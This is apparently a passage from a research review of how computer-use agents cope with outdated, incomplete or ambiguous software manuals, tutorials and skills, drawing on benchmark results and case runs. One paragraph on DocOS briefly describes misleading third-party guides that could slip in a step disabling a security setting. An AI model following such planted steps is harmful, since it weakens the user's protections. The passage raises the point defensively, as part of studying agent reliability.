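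Other problems had nothing to do with updates. Some tasks were ambiguous, some graders rejected correct solutions, and some applications loaded too slowly for the setup script. The figure of 300 is therefore not a count of interface changes. In many cases, the grader had gone out of date. Several graders looked for a particular structure in a web page and failed after a redesign, so the team rewrote them to check the page's address instead. An outdated grader and a failed agent both produce a score of zero, so anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the agent.

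The corrected benchmark also kept changing. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, *OSWorld*, found that the July 2025 update had changed most tasks and that the maintainers had since revised 10% of the task instructions. About 10% of the tasks also depended on live data from the web. An agent could solve about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal alone, and could rely heavily on Python scripts in another 30%. Interface changes would matter less in those tasks, so OSWorld would measure the effect of updates only roughly even if it stayed the same.

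Comparing scores from different dates doesn't show what caused a change, because the websites, the tasks, the graders and often the agents all changed too. Suppose an agent scores 60% in spring and 55% in autumn. Redesigned websites may have lowered its score by ten points while corrected graders raised it by five. Or the websites may have made no difference, and the new tasks may be harder. Finding out requires running the same agent on the same tasks with the old and new software. A migration test with GitLab, a code-hosting platform, comes closer to this and is described in a later section.

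Wu and colleagues partly tested how updates to phone apps affect agents. Their benchmark, *MobileBench-OL*, has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps and records the exact version of each app. When they tested agents on the latest versions two months after setting it up, performance changed by no more than 5%. If these apps are updated about as often as popular ones on Google Play, most had at least one new release in that time. Ordinary updates over a few weeks may therefore do little harm to an agent that works out its own steps from the screen.

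But the agents in this benchmark had no stored instructions that could go out of date. In a typical task, the agent has to set a 15-minute turn-off timer in the video app Bilibili and find the setting itself. The result therefore shows the effect of a changed interface, not the effect of outdated instructions. Outdated instructions could do more harm, because they might send the agent to the wrong menu before it has looked around.

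The small change in the total could also hide a large change in one app. The main set of everyday tasks covers 12 apps, and the best agent in the original test succeeded on 61% of those tasks. If a redesign made the agent fail every task in one app, its overall score would fall by only about five points, even though it would no longer work for someone who used it for that app every day.

Chance could also account for a change of this size, since single runs of the same coding agents differed by about as much in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. In addition, several of the 12 agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of the everyday tasks, so their scores couldn't have fallen by five points.

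Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare two agents on the latest apps as long as they test both at the same time. To reproduce the published scores, researchers should install the recorded versions.

### Old tutorials on live websites

Following old instructions is a more direct way to test whether they still work. In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this with thousands of web tutorials, although their aim was to produce training data.

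Keyword rules and a trained classifier picked out about 18.8 million likely tutorials from a large collection of web pages. GPT-4o mini then rewrote tutorials in a standard form with a goal, prerequisites, numbered steps and an expected result. The form has fields for the operating system and the application's name but not its version, so a version label can be lost in the rewriting.

A GPT-4o agent received each rewritten tutorial with a web address and tried to carry out the steps on the live website. GPT-4o also judged from the agent's actions and reasoning whether each run had succeeded, and only successful runs went into the training set. The 23,430 tutorials yielded 10,398 successful runs (44%) on 127 websites. The team's cost calculation uses a lower success rate of 39.9%.

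Between 56% and 60% of the attempts failed. The share that failed because the tutorial was outdated can't be higher than that and is probably much lower, because GPT-4o also made many mistakes when the software hadn't changed. On WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites, it completed only 13.1% of the tasks.

Some tutorials had expired without any change to the software. One was for booking a table at a Boston restaurant on April 22. The booking calendar opened to October 2024, and the agent got stuck trying to go back to April. The calendar may not have changed since the tutorial was written, and a manual for the current version would not have helped because the date had passed.

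The failure rate also doesn't set an upper limit on how many tutorials were outdated, because an agent can succeed with an outdated one, for example by finding a button that has been renamed. Under the judge's lenient instructions, a run could pass without the final click on "Save" or with only one of two subtasks done, and any run with more than eight correct actions could count as successful. An update that broke the last step of a tutorial would often have gone undetected. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 84% of cases.

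The tutorials were useful overall, though an unknown share were outdated. On 400 tasks, the agent succeeded on 52% with the tutorial's steps and about 16% with only the goal. The tutorials also supplied the address of the right page, so part of the gain came from starting in the right place. The 36-point difference averages over tutorials of unknown age, so it doesn't show whether the outdated ones helped or hurt. It does suggest that an agent this weak would have succeeded much less often if it had ignored every tutorial it couldn't date.

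Replaying the tutorials also helps with training because each training example records what the agent did on the live website, which may differ from what the tutorial told it to do. If the agent corrected an outdated step, the model learns the corrected version, which stays current only until the website changes again.

Other pipelines don't replay the procedure in the current software. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has turned video tutorials into more than a million training samples. An AI model works out from the video what the presenter clicked and typed, and the pipeline pairs each action with a screenshot from the same recording.

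Each screenshot and action therefore come from the same version, but that version may be years old. Such data can still teach a model to find a button from a description, and the trained model improved on tests of this skill. But the data may also teach the model menu paths that no longer exist. The pipeline removes videos with arrows and colored boxes over the buttons, because a model could learn to follow the arrows instead of reading the screen. A video that clearly shows an old interface would pass that filter.

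### Skills that nobody updates

Many skills on public marketplaces seem to go without updates once published. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,497 software engineering skills from four marketplaces. Of these, only ClawHub provides version data. Most of the skills there had no update after their first release, and 969 had a single version.

A skill with only one version isn't necessarily outdated. The number of skill updates rose sharply from December 2025, and the researchers finished collecting data in June 2026, so many of the skills may have been only a few months old. A long version history doesn't prove that a skill is carefully maintained either. Among the skills with the most versions, the researchers found some whose authors had repeatedly released essentially the same content.

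Missing source files are a clearer sign of neglect. Of the 13,564 relevant skills the researchers had before the final count, 2,067 (15%) came from repositories that no longer existed. An agent that had already downloaded one of those skills could keep using it, with nobody left to correct it.

The marketplaces rate skills mainly for security and general quality. One also rates whether a skill can run reliably in a test environment, which might catch some outdated steps. But none of the published criteria involves checking a skill against the current release of its software. Such a check would be useful because 64% of the skills are mainly plain-language instructions, which don't produce an error when a menu moves. About 74% of the skills include some way to verify the result, so an agent may notice when a step has stopped working.

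## Correct instructions that still fail: gaps and ambiguity

Agents also fail with instructions that are correct for the software version they are using. These failures can shrink the drop in performance caused by outdated instructions, because an agent that gains nothing from a current manual will do about as well with an outdated one, unless the old text misleads it.

### Instructions that work for people

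Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Evol*, studied Agent S2, which searches the web before each task and condenses what it finds into a list of subtasks. They sampled 50 OSWorld tasks and found that a person with no other knowledge of the software could complete 45 of them (90%) from the retrieved text. The best agent's success rate was only 41%.

The 41% is about twice what Agent S2 averaged with GPT-4o on the whole benchmark, so the two figures may not describe the same runs. If they do, the agent failed at least 54% of the tasks for which it had correct instructions. The sample had only 50 tasks, so the true share of usable instructions could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

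The survey counted whole sets of instructions that a person could follow to the end. Microsoft Research Asia's *UI-Evol*, a summary for general readers, instead describes the instructions themselves as 90% correct, which would be a different finding. In the step model, if each of ten steps had a 90% chance of being right and the agent never recovered from an error, it would complete only 35% of tasks, and errors in the text would then explain the failures.

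People can follow incomplete instructions because they fill in what the text leaves out. In one of the paper's two example cases, a spreadsheet task, the instructions for one subtask were little more than to summarize a column and adjust the cell reference. Someone who has used a spreadsheet can work out the details, but the agent failed.

In the other case, the agent had to capitalize the first letter of every word in a LibreOffice Writer document. The web instructions were to select the text by clicking and dragging. The agent's first drag selected only part of the document, and its second moved the selected text to the end of the passage, which ruined the document. A person can see the selection grow and correct it before releasing the mouse, but an agent typically issues the drag as a command and sees the result in the next screenshot. Pressing Ctrl+A would have selected everything in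 one step.

UI-Evol revises the instructions after the agent has tried them. In the first stage, called Retrace, an AI model compares the screenshots before and after each step and writes down what happened. The agent's own record shows only what it meant to do. In the Writer task, the agent meant to select the whole document, but Retrace recorded that it had selected only part of it.

In the second stage, Critique, a model compares this record with the web instructions. It judges whether the agent completed the task, looks for deviations from the instructions and their causes, and notes any other approach the agent tried. It then rewrites the instructions and explains the changes. For the Writer task, it replaced the drag with Ctrl+A.

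Over three runs of OSWorld's 369 tasks, the revised instructions raised average success from 19.5% to 22.0% with GPT-4o and from 25.6% to 28.4% with OpenAI's o3. The standard deviation between runs fell from 1.00 to 0.71 points with GPT-4o and from 1.09 to 0.26 points with o3, although three runs are too few to estimate it well. Newer models have long outperformed both.

The tests also used the same tasks that had produced the revisions, so the gain is evidence that a second attempt can benefit from the first, but not that the revised instructions would help with other tasks in the same program. Even with instructions revised for the task it was doing, the o3 agent failed 72% of the time.

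Critique also treats the web instructions as a mostly reliable reference. If they were outdated, an agent that found a good way around a missing menu would appear to deviate from them. The task-completion check might catch this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on outdated instructions.

### Finding the right page and following it

*DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could both find and follow instructions. The benchmark has 817 tasks in 20 desktop applications, and each task is based on a page of official documentation. More than half of the tasks are for two programming tools, PyCharm and IntelliJ IDEA. The agent has 15 steps in a web browser to find the right page and then 50 steps to carry out the task.

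Each phase has its own score. A search succeeds if the address of the page the agent ends on contains the address of the correct page, and a second search score gives partial credit for reaching the right part of the site. The execution score is the share of tasks completed. To separate the two skills further, Liu and colleagues also ran the agents with no document and with the correct document supplied:

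| Model | Found the right page | Completed with no document | Completed after own search | Completed with correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.5% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.9% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

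Qwen3-VL-8B found the right page far more often than the other models but completed only about 4% of the tasks. Supplying the correct page raised each model's score by less than two points. An experiment with these agents would probably show that outdated instructions reduce performance only slightly, but only because the agents hardly used the manual.

Such small differences could also come from flaws in the test. Reviewers checked 160 of the tasks and found that 12 did not meet the standard for clear, workable instructions. Some of the percentages do not fit the stated number of tasks, which suggests not every agent ran on the full set. One printed example, an IntelliJ IDEA task, gives a page about the Godot game engine as the correct address.

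The benchmark may also develop its own version mismatch. Several of the correct addresses, including Blender's, lead to the newest edition of the manual, but the applications are stored in disk images. Unless someone updates the images, the instructions will gradually become too new for the software.

In the failed searches Liu and colleagues examined, agents most often reached the official site but stayed on a loosely related page. Others relied on third-party pages or started the task without searching. During execution, some agents opened the correct panel but never changed the setting. Others did not enter a required mode, such as Edit Mode, so their later actions had no effect.

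In DocOS, third-party pages such as blogs and tutorials often gave incomplete instructions that led agents to take wrong actions. Such pages may also be out of date or deliberately misleading. For example, a guide to exporting a file might include a step to turn off a security setting, and a search system that prefers recent pages could rank it above a genuine guide from last year. An agent therefore needs to consider who published the instructions and when, and whether a step involves more access than the task requires.

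### Results with stronger agents

All six models in that test were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model on a different benchmark, pairing each of 360 OSWorld tasks with one tutorial. For 110 of the tasks, an annotator had completed the task by following the tutorial, so those instructions were known to work.

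On those 110 tasks, with up to 50 steps, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 75.3% of the time without the tutorial and 76.2% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 55.9% to 61.5%. The stronger model had less to learn from the tutorials, but it still failed almost a quarter of the tasks even with instructions that had worked for a person.

Agents may fail partly because they misjudge their own progress. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify 2,116 failed runs in which the agent could see real screenshots of where each possible action would lead. The most common problem was that the agent could not tell whether the task was complete. A tutorial that lists only clicks gives the agent little help in judging this.

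Tutorials helped more with unfamiliar software. On 169 tasks in scientific applications, they raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 29.0% to 44.2%. Gemini wrote these tutorials after searching the web and looking at each task's first screenshot, so it could name the actual files and menus. No one checked the tutorials. For 17 of 20 sampled everyday tasks, a reviewer preferred Gemini's tutorial to the verified web tutorial.

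Gemini's tutorials also had gaps. One task was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program. The tutorial gave three ways to do it, starting with pressing G, but didn't mention that the key works only after a click on the 3D view. The agent pressed G, nothing happened, and it used up its five steps before trying the other options. When it could try all three on copies of the machine, it found that only the right-click menu worked. Nothing was outdated, but to an observer the failure would look as if an update had removed the shortcut.

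The models' small size does not fully explain why correct documents helped so little in DocOS, because two of the same models gained much more elsewhere. Across all 360 of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, tutorials raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 34.5% to 45.6%. In that test, a separate model located the on-screen elements, and each tutorial was specific to its task.

The other model is UI-TARS-1.5-7B. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) had a larger model turn sections of the manual into a plan for each task. With the plan, the agent's success on spreadsheet tasks rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, though the 25.5% comes from a single run. The larger model's own knowledge may account for some of the gain. In one example, the agent failed without a plan, repeating the same three clicks 16 times. It finished in five steps with a plan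 based on the manual and in seven with a plan written without the manual.

Yoon and colleagues used a 2021 manual for the spreadsheet program, so some of its details may have been outdated. They also point out that a user's settings or permissions can make the interface differ from the manual. Even a current manual can describe a button that an administrator has hidden on a particular computer.

Manuals have had mixed effects on strong models that control software through code and so don't have to find buttons. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) compared four models with and without official documentation for eight desktop applications. The documentation raised one model's success rate by 1.4 points and lowered the rates of the other three, including Claude Opus 4.6, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

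The way a manual is organized may affect how much it helps an agent. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the documentation for the business software ERPNext was arranged by task, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 find names it could not have discovered otherwise. With ServiceNow's documentation, the agent chose needlessly complicated strategies and spent much of its budget reading.

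### Why a successful agent fails on a repeat

An agent can also fail with an instruction it has followed successfully before. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

They considered three possible causes: chance, unclear task descriptions, and the agent's choice of a different strategy each time. In the main experiments, each model attempted each task three times under several conditions. These are the shares of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

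| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Original, with cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Original, with retries after "try again" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, with retries after specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
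| Clarified, with a plan revised once more | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The researchers first removed the randomness from how three smaller models generate text. Two models became more consistent and one became less consistent. None became fully reliable, so randomness is not the whole explanation.

They then changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which affected how the applications worked. Claude became significantly less reliable. GPT-5's decline was too small to rule out chance, and Kimi hardly changed. An update that changes only a program's appearance might therefore make some agents less reliable, even if every instruction stays correct. This is another reason to test old and current instructions on the same version.

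GPT-5 clarified each task's instruction by reading the grading program and adding anything the program checked that the instruction omitted, such as an exact file name. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten tasks by hand, mostly because the rewriting had made them impossible. The clarified instructions helped all three models, though Kimi gained the least.

Some of that gain came from working around faulty graders. One task asked for five addresses in a document, but the grader accepted only three, so the clarified version asked for three. A real user who wanted five addresses would have been worse off with the clarified version, which would have produced only three. So the results probably overstate how much clearer writing would help outside a benchmark.

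The retries have a similar problem. After a failure, a simulated user who knew what the grader checked told the agent what was wrong. Every model did better with this feedback than with a bare "try again", especially Kimi. In one case, though, the user had asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off dimming, but the grader checked a different setting, the inactivity timeout. The feedback named that setting and the value it needed, which few real users could do.

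The researchers used plans from earlier runs to test the effect of the agent's strategy. The plans made GPT-5 and Kimi more reliable but Claude less reliable, and a further revision recovered only most of Claude's loss. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often works through code, whose effects may not be visible in the screenshots used to write the plan. A stored procedure can therefore make an agent less reliable even when the software has not changed, so it is worth checking for this before blaming an update.

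### How an update can make a clear instruction ambiguous

Two tasks in that study used ordinary phrases that could refer to more than one control. "Make Times New Roman the default font" could apply to the open document or to all new documents. GPT-5 changed the open document, but the grader checked for a change to the default for new documents. "Add a note" to a slide could mean a comment or speaker notes. Kimi added a comment, but the grader checked for speaker notes.

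An update can make a clear instruction ambiguous. Suppose a presentation program had a "Note" button that added text for the speaker to read, and an update replaced it with two buttons, "Comment" and "Speaker notes". The old manual's instruction, "click Note and type the text", could now reasonably refer to either button.

When two buttons match an instruction, the agent can pick one and carry on, whereas a missing button would give it a reason to search. Neither choice produces an error, so a wrong one fails silently. An agent that picks at random will be right half the time, and if a task has two such steps, it will get both right only a quarter of the time.

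An update can also make an instruction ambiguous without changing the button it refers to. If the update adds a second "Export" button in another panel, "click Export" matches both. An automatic check that only confirms the original button still exists would miss this. A better check would also count the other elements that fit the description.

Stating the intent or the expected result is often enough for the agent to choose between the new buttons. For example, if the manual says "add a note that only the speaker can see", the agent can tell which button to use. More detail about the old interface would not necessarily be enough.

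### Asking instead of guessing

When the instructions don't specify which option to choose, the agent can ask the user. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, AutoGLM had no way to ask, and it completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Fairy, which was weaker at carrying out tasks but could ask questions, did better than stronger agents on the ambiguous tasks.

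Newer agents can ask users questions but seldom do. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left some requirements unstated, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of such cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five did worse. The simulated users may have been part of the problem, because 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

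An agent that guesses can still score well. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents images from a first-person camera and ambiguous requests to choose an item on a website. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. Three of the models had 64 successful runs between them, and in 55 of those the agent had not resolved which item the user meant. The success rate alone does not show this, and guessing could fail badly on a task where the obvious guess is wrong.

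Asking the user about the interface may not help if they have never seen the new version. Someone who relied on the old "Note" button may not know the difference between the two new ones. But they can answer "Should the audience be able to see this text?", and the agent can use the answer to choose the right button.

Users can also prevent some of the ambiguity. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked about unclear limits on what they were allowed to do. It recommends that users first state which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, then identify the relevant files and versions. For a stored procedure, users could include the release it was written for. *AM-Bench* based its recommendations on the agents' failures but did not test whether they work.

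## Manuals for the wrong version: a record from scientific software

When no manual exists for the installed version of a program, people usually make do with one for another version. Li, Peng and colleagues did this in *Science CUA* (2026) when they built skills for six scientific programs. They published complete runs, success rates with and without the manuals, and a method for correcting the skills afterwards, though they didn't plan the mismatches as an experiment.

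| Program | Used for | Installed version | Manual's version | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAlgebra | Graphs and calculations | 24.11.70 | 20.12 (older) | 31 |
| Celestia | Astronomy | 1.7.0 | 1.6.1 (older) | 33 |
| GRASS GIS | Maps | 8.4.1 | 8.4.1 | 34 |
| ChimeraX | Molecular structures | 1.9 | 1.9 | 28 |
| Lean 4 | Checking proofs | 4.14.0 | 4.26.0 (newer) | 26 |
| TeXstudio | Scientific documents | 4.8.6 | 4.9.8 (newer) | 16 |

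The 168 test tasks come from the ScienceBoard benchmark. Li and colleagues audited its 169 tasks, revised 37 and removed one that needed a Google account. Some graders didn't fit the installed software either. One checked that GRASS GIS listed a column's type as CHARACTER, but the installed version lists it as TEXT. The researchers also turned off software updates because a notification appeared at every start and the agent used up steps closing it.

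### How a manual becomes a library

Their system, ScienceCUA, divides a manual's content into skills and references. One skill, for example, is a procedure for plotting a surface in KAlgebra. References contain facts that many tasks share, such as the names of KAlgebra's functions.

A program first splits the manual into passages and records the source of each. One AI model then groups commands, syntax rules and shortcuts into references. Another looks for goals the manual supports, and a third works out the actions and expected screens for each goal. A fourth combines related procedures into skills. An automatic check rejects any quotation that doesn't match the manual exactly.

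At this stage, ScienceCUA doesn't run the software but infers the expected screens from the text. The quotation check stops a model from inventing a menu, but it can't detect that a menu existed only in the old version. ScienceCUA's skill format, like the one from Fu and colleagues, has a place for preconditions but none for the software version.

In the main tests, the agent read the names and descriptions of all the entries before each task and loaded up to three. One KAlgebra task shows why it may need both references and skills. The agent had to load a script that defined a vector and then calculate an inner product. With references alone, it spent its five turns looking for the command that loads a script. With skills alone, it loaded the script but entered function names that KAlgebra doesn't recognize. With both, it completed the task after correcting a wrong intermediate result.

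### A missing window in Celestia

One Celestia task is to show the orbits of dwarf planets but not those of moons. In the installed version, a toolbar button labelled O opens a list with a checkbox for each kind of object. In the manual, the checkboxes are in a window called View Options. The agent, which used xAI's model Grok-4.6, loaded a reference that gave this old location. It also loaded a skill that mentioned only a keyboard shortcut for planet orbits. The run lasted five actions:

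1. The O button is visible from the start, but the agent expects to find View Options in the Display menu and opens that.
2. The entry isn't there, so the agent clicks the View menu.
3. The menu doesn't open, and the agent tries again with Alt+V.
4. View Options isn't in this menu either. The agent selects Guides, which might contain orbit settings, and this hides the toolbar.
5. The agent now recognizes that it needs the O button, but it has to use its last action to try to bring the toolbar back.

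The agent never reached the checkboxes. The old location explains most of the wasted actions, but the third was spent on a menu that failed to open, which could happen with any manual. Li and colleagues don't show the same task without the manual, so it isn't clear whether the agent would have used the O button straight away without it.

The manual may also describe a different edition of Celestia. In *Reorganizing the Windows view option dialog*, the developer Vincent treats this window as part of the Windows edition, but the test computer ran an edition built with the Qt toolkit. If the manual's pictures come from Windows, a newer Windows manual might have led the agent to the same wrong menus. The features also changed. The Celestia Project's list of changes includes separate display options for dwarf planets and minor moons, so both the edition and the version may have contributed to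 the failure.

### A false limit in KAlgebra

The KAlgebra manual limits 3D graphs to formulas in x and y ("Z cannot be defined yet"), but the installed version also accepts equations that contain z. ScienceCUA copied the old limit into a skill as a precondition.

One task was to plot the surface $2x^2 + 3y^2 - z^2 = 1$, which is shaped like a cooling tower. To stay within the limit, the agent solved the equation for z and entered the positive square root:

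$$z = \sqrt{2x^2 + 3y^2 - 1}$$

KAlgebra accepted the formula and drew a graph without an error message. But the formula left out the negative root, so the graph showed only the upper half of the surface, and the agent failed the task. In another task, the agent had to plot a sphere but drew only the upper hemisphere. It zoomed out, but the lower half didn't appear.

In Celestia, the agent opened the Display menu, saw that the entry was missing and started to search. In the step model's terms, it noticed the broken step but ran out of actions before it recovered. The KAlgebra agent had no similar cue, because nothing on the screen contradicts the limit until someone enters an equation with z, and the skill gave the agent a reason not to try. Half a surface does show that something is wrong, but the formula seems the obvious cause, so the agent could see the bad result without realizing that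 the instruction was responsible.

A current manual would probably not have helped. *The KAlgebra Handbook* (Pol, 2009) already gave the limit, and the edition labelled 20.12 (Pol, 2020) repeated it with small changes in wording. The sentence also appears on *3D Graphs*, a page of the official documentation from KDE, which develops KAlgebra. Google Melange's *Update KAlgebra handbook*, a volunteer task with Pol as mentor, describes parts of the handbook as outdated and includes checking that everything in it is true.

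It isn't known when KAlgebra began to accept equations with z. If version 20.12 already accepted them, the manual was wrong even for the version on its label, and the four-year gap between the manual and the installed software didn't cause the failure. Entering one of these equations in version 20.12 would settle this.

### From failed runs to a revised skill

ScienceCUA corrects its library by practicing on 108 further tasks. Unlike with UI-Evol, none of them is in the final test.

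The agent gets up to three attempts at each practice task. If the first succeeds, the library stays as it is. After a failure, an AI model studies the run and chooses one main cause. If the agent mainly misread the screen or clicked the wrong place, the model changes nothing. If an entry the agent loaded is wrong or incomplete, the model rewrites it. If the library lacks something the task requires, the model searches the official documentation and writes a new entry if it finds enough support there.

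The revised skill entry must then pass a test. ScienceCUA resets the software and starts a new session in which the agent has the entry but no record of earlier attempts. With that record, the agent might succeed by remembering what had failed, and a later agent with only the entry would fail again. This test, unlike a gate, happens only once, before ScienceCUA adds the entry to the library.

The cooling-tower task took all three attempts. After the first failure, the model proposed a different square root function, which KAlgebra didn't recognize. On the second attempt, the agent had the records of both failed runs. It opened KAlgebra's Help and searched the handbook, but found no method that worked. The model then proposed writing the square root as a power, which again produced half the surface. Both proposals changed the formula but left the limit on z in place.

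For the third attempt, the agent had records of four failed runs, with twelve screenshots. It entered `(x,y,z)->2*x^2+3*y^2-z^2-1`, and the whole surface appeared. The model rewrote the skill to allow formulas with z, and the new version passed a fresh run.

The first proposal for the sphere task was to plot the upper and lower halves one after the other, but the fresh run still produced a single hemisphere. On the next attempt, the agent found that the second formula replaces the first, so it entered the sphere's equation directly, which worked. ScienceCUA merged the two revisions into one skill and ran both practice tasks again to check that nothing had been lost. With the merged skill, the agent also completed three test tasks that it had failed with the initial library.

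A useless revision can still pass a fresh run by chance. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time whatever the skill contains, a useless revision has a 30% chance of passing. After a successful later attempt, ScienceCUA allows up to three tries at writing a revision that passes, so if all three are useless, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. ScienceCUA also doesn't rerun unrelated practice tasks, so it could miss a revision that helps with one task and harms another. The final test would reveal widespread harm of this kind, but not which entry caused it.

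### The effect on success rates

Li and colleagues tested four models on the 168 tasks and revised the library for two of them. The table gives the average success rate across the six programs:

| | Qwen-3.8 Max | GLM-5.2 | Grok-4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 38.82% | 15.86% | 37.47% | 51.40% |
| Manual text in the prompt | 42.04% | 17.39% | 40.89% | 53.33% |
| Retrieved passages | 40.29% | 19.64% | 41.50% | 54.73% |
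| Initial library | 45.27% | 21.93% | 44.70% | 57.16% |
| Revised library | Not tested | Not tested | 54.59% | 65.81% |

Putting the manual's text in the prompt added 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. For GRASS GIS, the prompt included only about 3% of the manual because the full text has 12 million characters. The initial library added 5.8 to 7.2 points, and revising it added another 9.9 points with Grok-4.6 and 8.7 with GPT-5.5.

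Each program counts equally in these averages, so a single TeXstudio task moves the average by about one point. The practice tasks use the same types of operations as the test tasks, with different objects and values, so users whose work differs more from the practice tasks might gain less from revision.

Even the outdated manuals were better than none. The initial library raised all four models' success rates on both KAlgebra and Celestia. It also helped in two further tests, where Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.5 ran in their developers' own agent programs and could open entries at any time. In the main test, Grok-4.6 completed 16 of the 33 Celestia tasks with the library and 12 without it. The manuals contributed to failures on particular tasks, but their net harm was negative, as it was for the unfamiliar program in the three-arm example.

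Stronger models have less to gain from manuals. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.19% with no manual, well above GPT-5.5 with the revised library, and only 77.30% when given that library itself. Li and colleagues suggest that outdated guidance could even make a strong model worse, but they didn't test Astra with the unrevised library. Even the best agent in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), another benchmark of scientific software, succeeded on only about 70% of the tasks on average and about 40% of the most difficult set.

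Li and colleagues tested what the failure records contributed by repeating the revision without showing the records to the agent on later attempts. The average fell from 54.59% to 48.20% with Grok-4.6 and from 65.81% to 60.42% with GPT-5.5. On KAlgebra, the loss was 9.68 points with both models. On Celestia, it was 9.09 points with Grok-4.6 and 6.06 with GPT-5.5.

Those are the two programs with older manuals, which fits the idea that the records help agents stop following outdated instructions. But each loss is only two or three tasks, and results can vary by that much between identical runs. The records also came with advice not to follow a skill mechanically if the screen suggests a version mismatch. If the researchers removed that advice along with the records, its absence could explain part of the loss.

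### Searching by version number

A more direct remedy would be to look for documentation that matches the installed version. Li and colleagues compared ScienceCUA with SkillFoundry, which searches the web for material using only a program's name and version number. SkillFoundry's skills scored 3.6 to 6.8 points lower than ScienceCUA's initial library with all four models. Qwen-3.8 Max did slightly worse with them than with no manual. On KAlgebra, Grok-4.6 completed 19 of the 31 tasks without help and 14 with SkillFoundry's skills.

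Matching the version may still be useful. A search can't find a manual for the right version if none exists, and KAlgebra's official handbook is still labeled 20.12. Li and colleagues don't report which versions SkillFoundry's sources described, so its skills may have been as outdated as ScienceCUA's.

SkillFoundry (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) was also built for other work, mainly computational biology, where an agent writes and runs code. It tests a skill by running scripts, which can't reveal that a menu has moved. In the team's own tests, its skills helped a coding agent on five of six scientific datasets and made no difference on the sixth. SkillFoundry improves a library over repeated cycles, whereas Li and colleagues ran one cycle for each program.

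The other comparison system, VisualSkill, used the same manuals as ScienceCUA but kept their pictures. Its skills lowered the Celestia score in only one of the six tests, by one task, even though the Celestia manual shows the old View Options window and old screenshots could mislead an agent.

Li and colleagues used only the first half of VisualSkill. In the second half, agents explore the running program and add what they find to the skills, partly because manuals are often outdated. In *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) tested both halves with Claude Opus 4.6 on eight sets of tasks. The average score rose from 0.303 without skills to 0.363 with skills from the manuals and 0.456 after exploration.

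The manual lowered the score in one program, the animation tool OpenToonz, from 0.210 to 0.145. After exploration the score rose to 0.274. One would expect this pattern from an outdated manual, but an incomplete manual could also produce it. The exploring agents also studied failed practice runs, so they may have learned things that no edition of the manual contains.

### How much of the gain came from fixing mismatches

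ScienceCUA's revisions also fill gaps in manuals for the right version. The initial library listed `d.vect`, a GRASS GIS command for drawing maps, without the options that many tasks needed. After the agent failed to draw countries with red borders and no fill, it got a new reference with those options, taken from the official manual. It then completed three test tasks it had failed before, which involved a fill color, a line width and a symbol size. The manual matched the installed version, so this improvement had nothing to do with outdated instructions.

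GRASS GIS also gained more from revision than any other program with Grok-4.6, at 20.59 points. Converting the published percentages back into tasks and grouping the programs by the age of their manuals gives the net number of additional tasks completed after revision:

| Manual compared with the software | Test tasks | Additional tasks, Grok-4.6 | Additional tasks, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older (KAlgebra, Celestia) | 64 | 8 (12.5 points) | 7 (10.9 points) |
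| Same version (GRASS GIS, ChimeraX) | 62 | 7 (11.3 points) | 5 (8.1 points) |
| Newer (Lean 4, TeXstudio) | 42 | 3 (7.1 points) | 3 (7.1 points) |

Programs with matching manuals gained almost as much from revision as those with older manuals, which gained only one to three points more. Revision therefore didn't work mainly by repairing version mismatches, and the total gain isn't a measure of the harm those mismatches caused.

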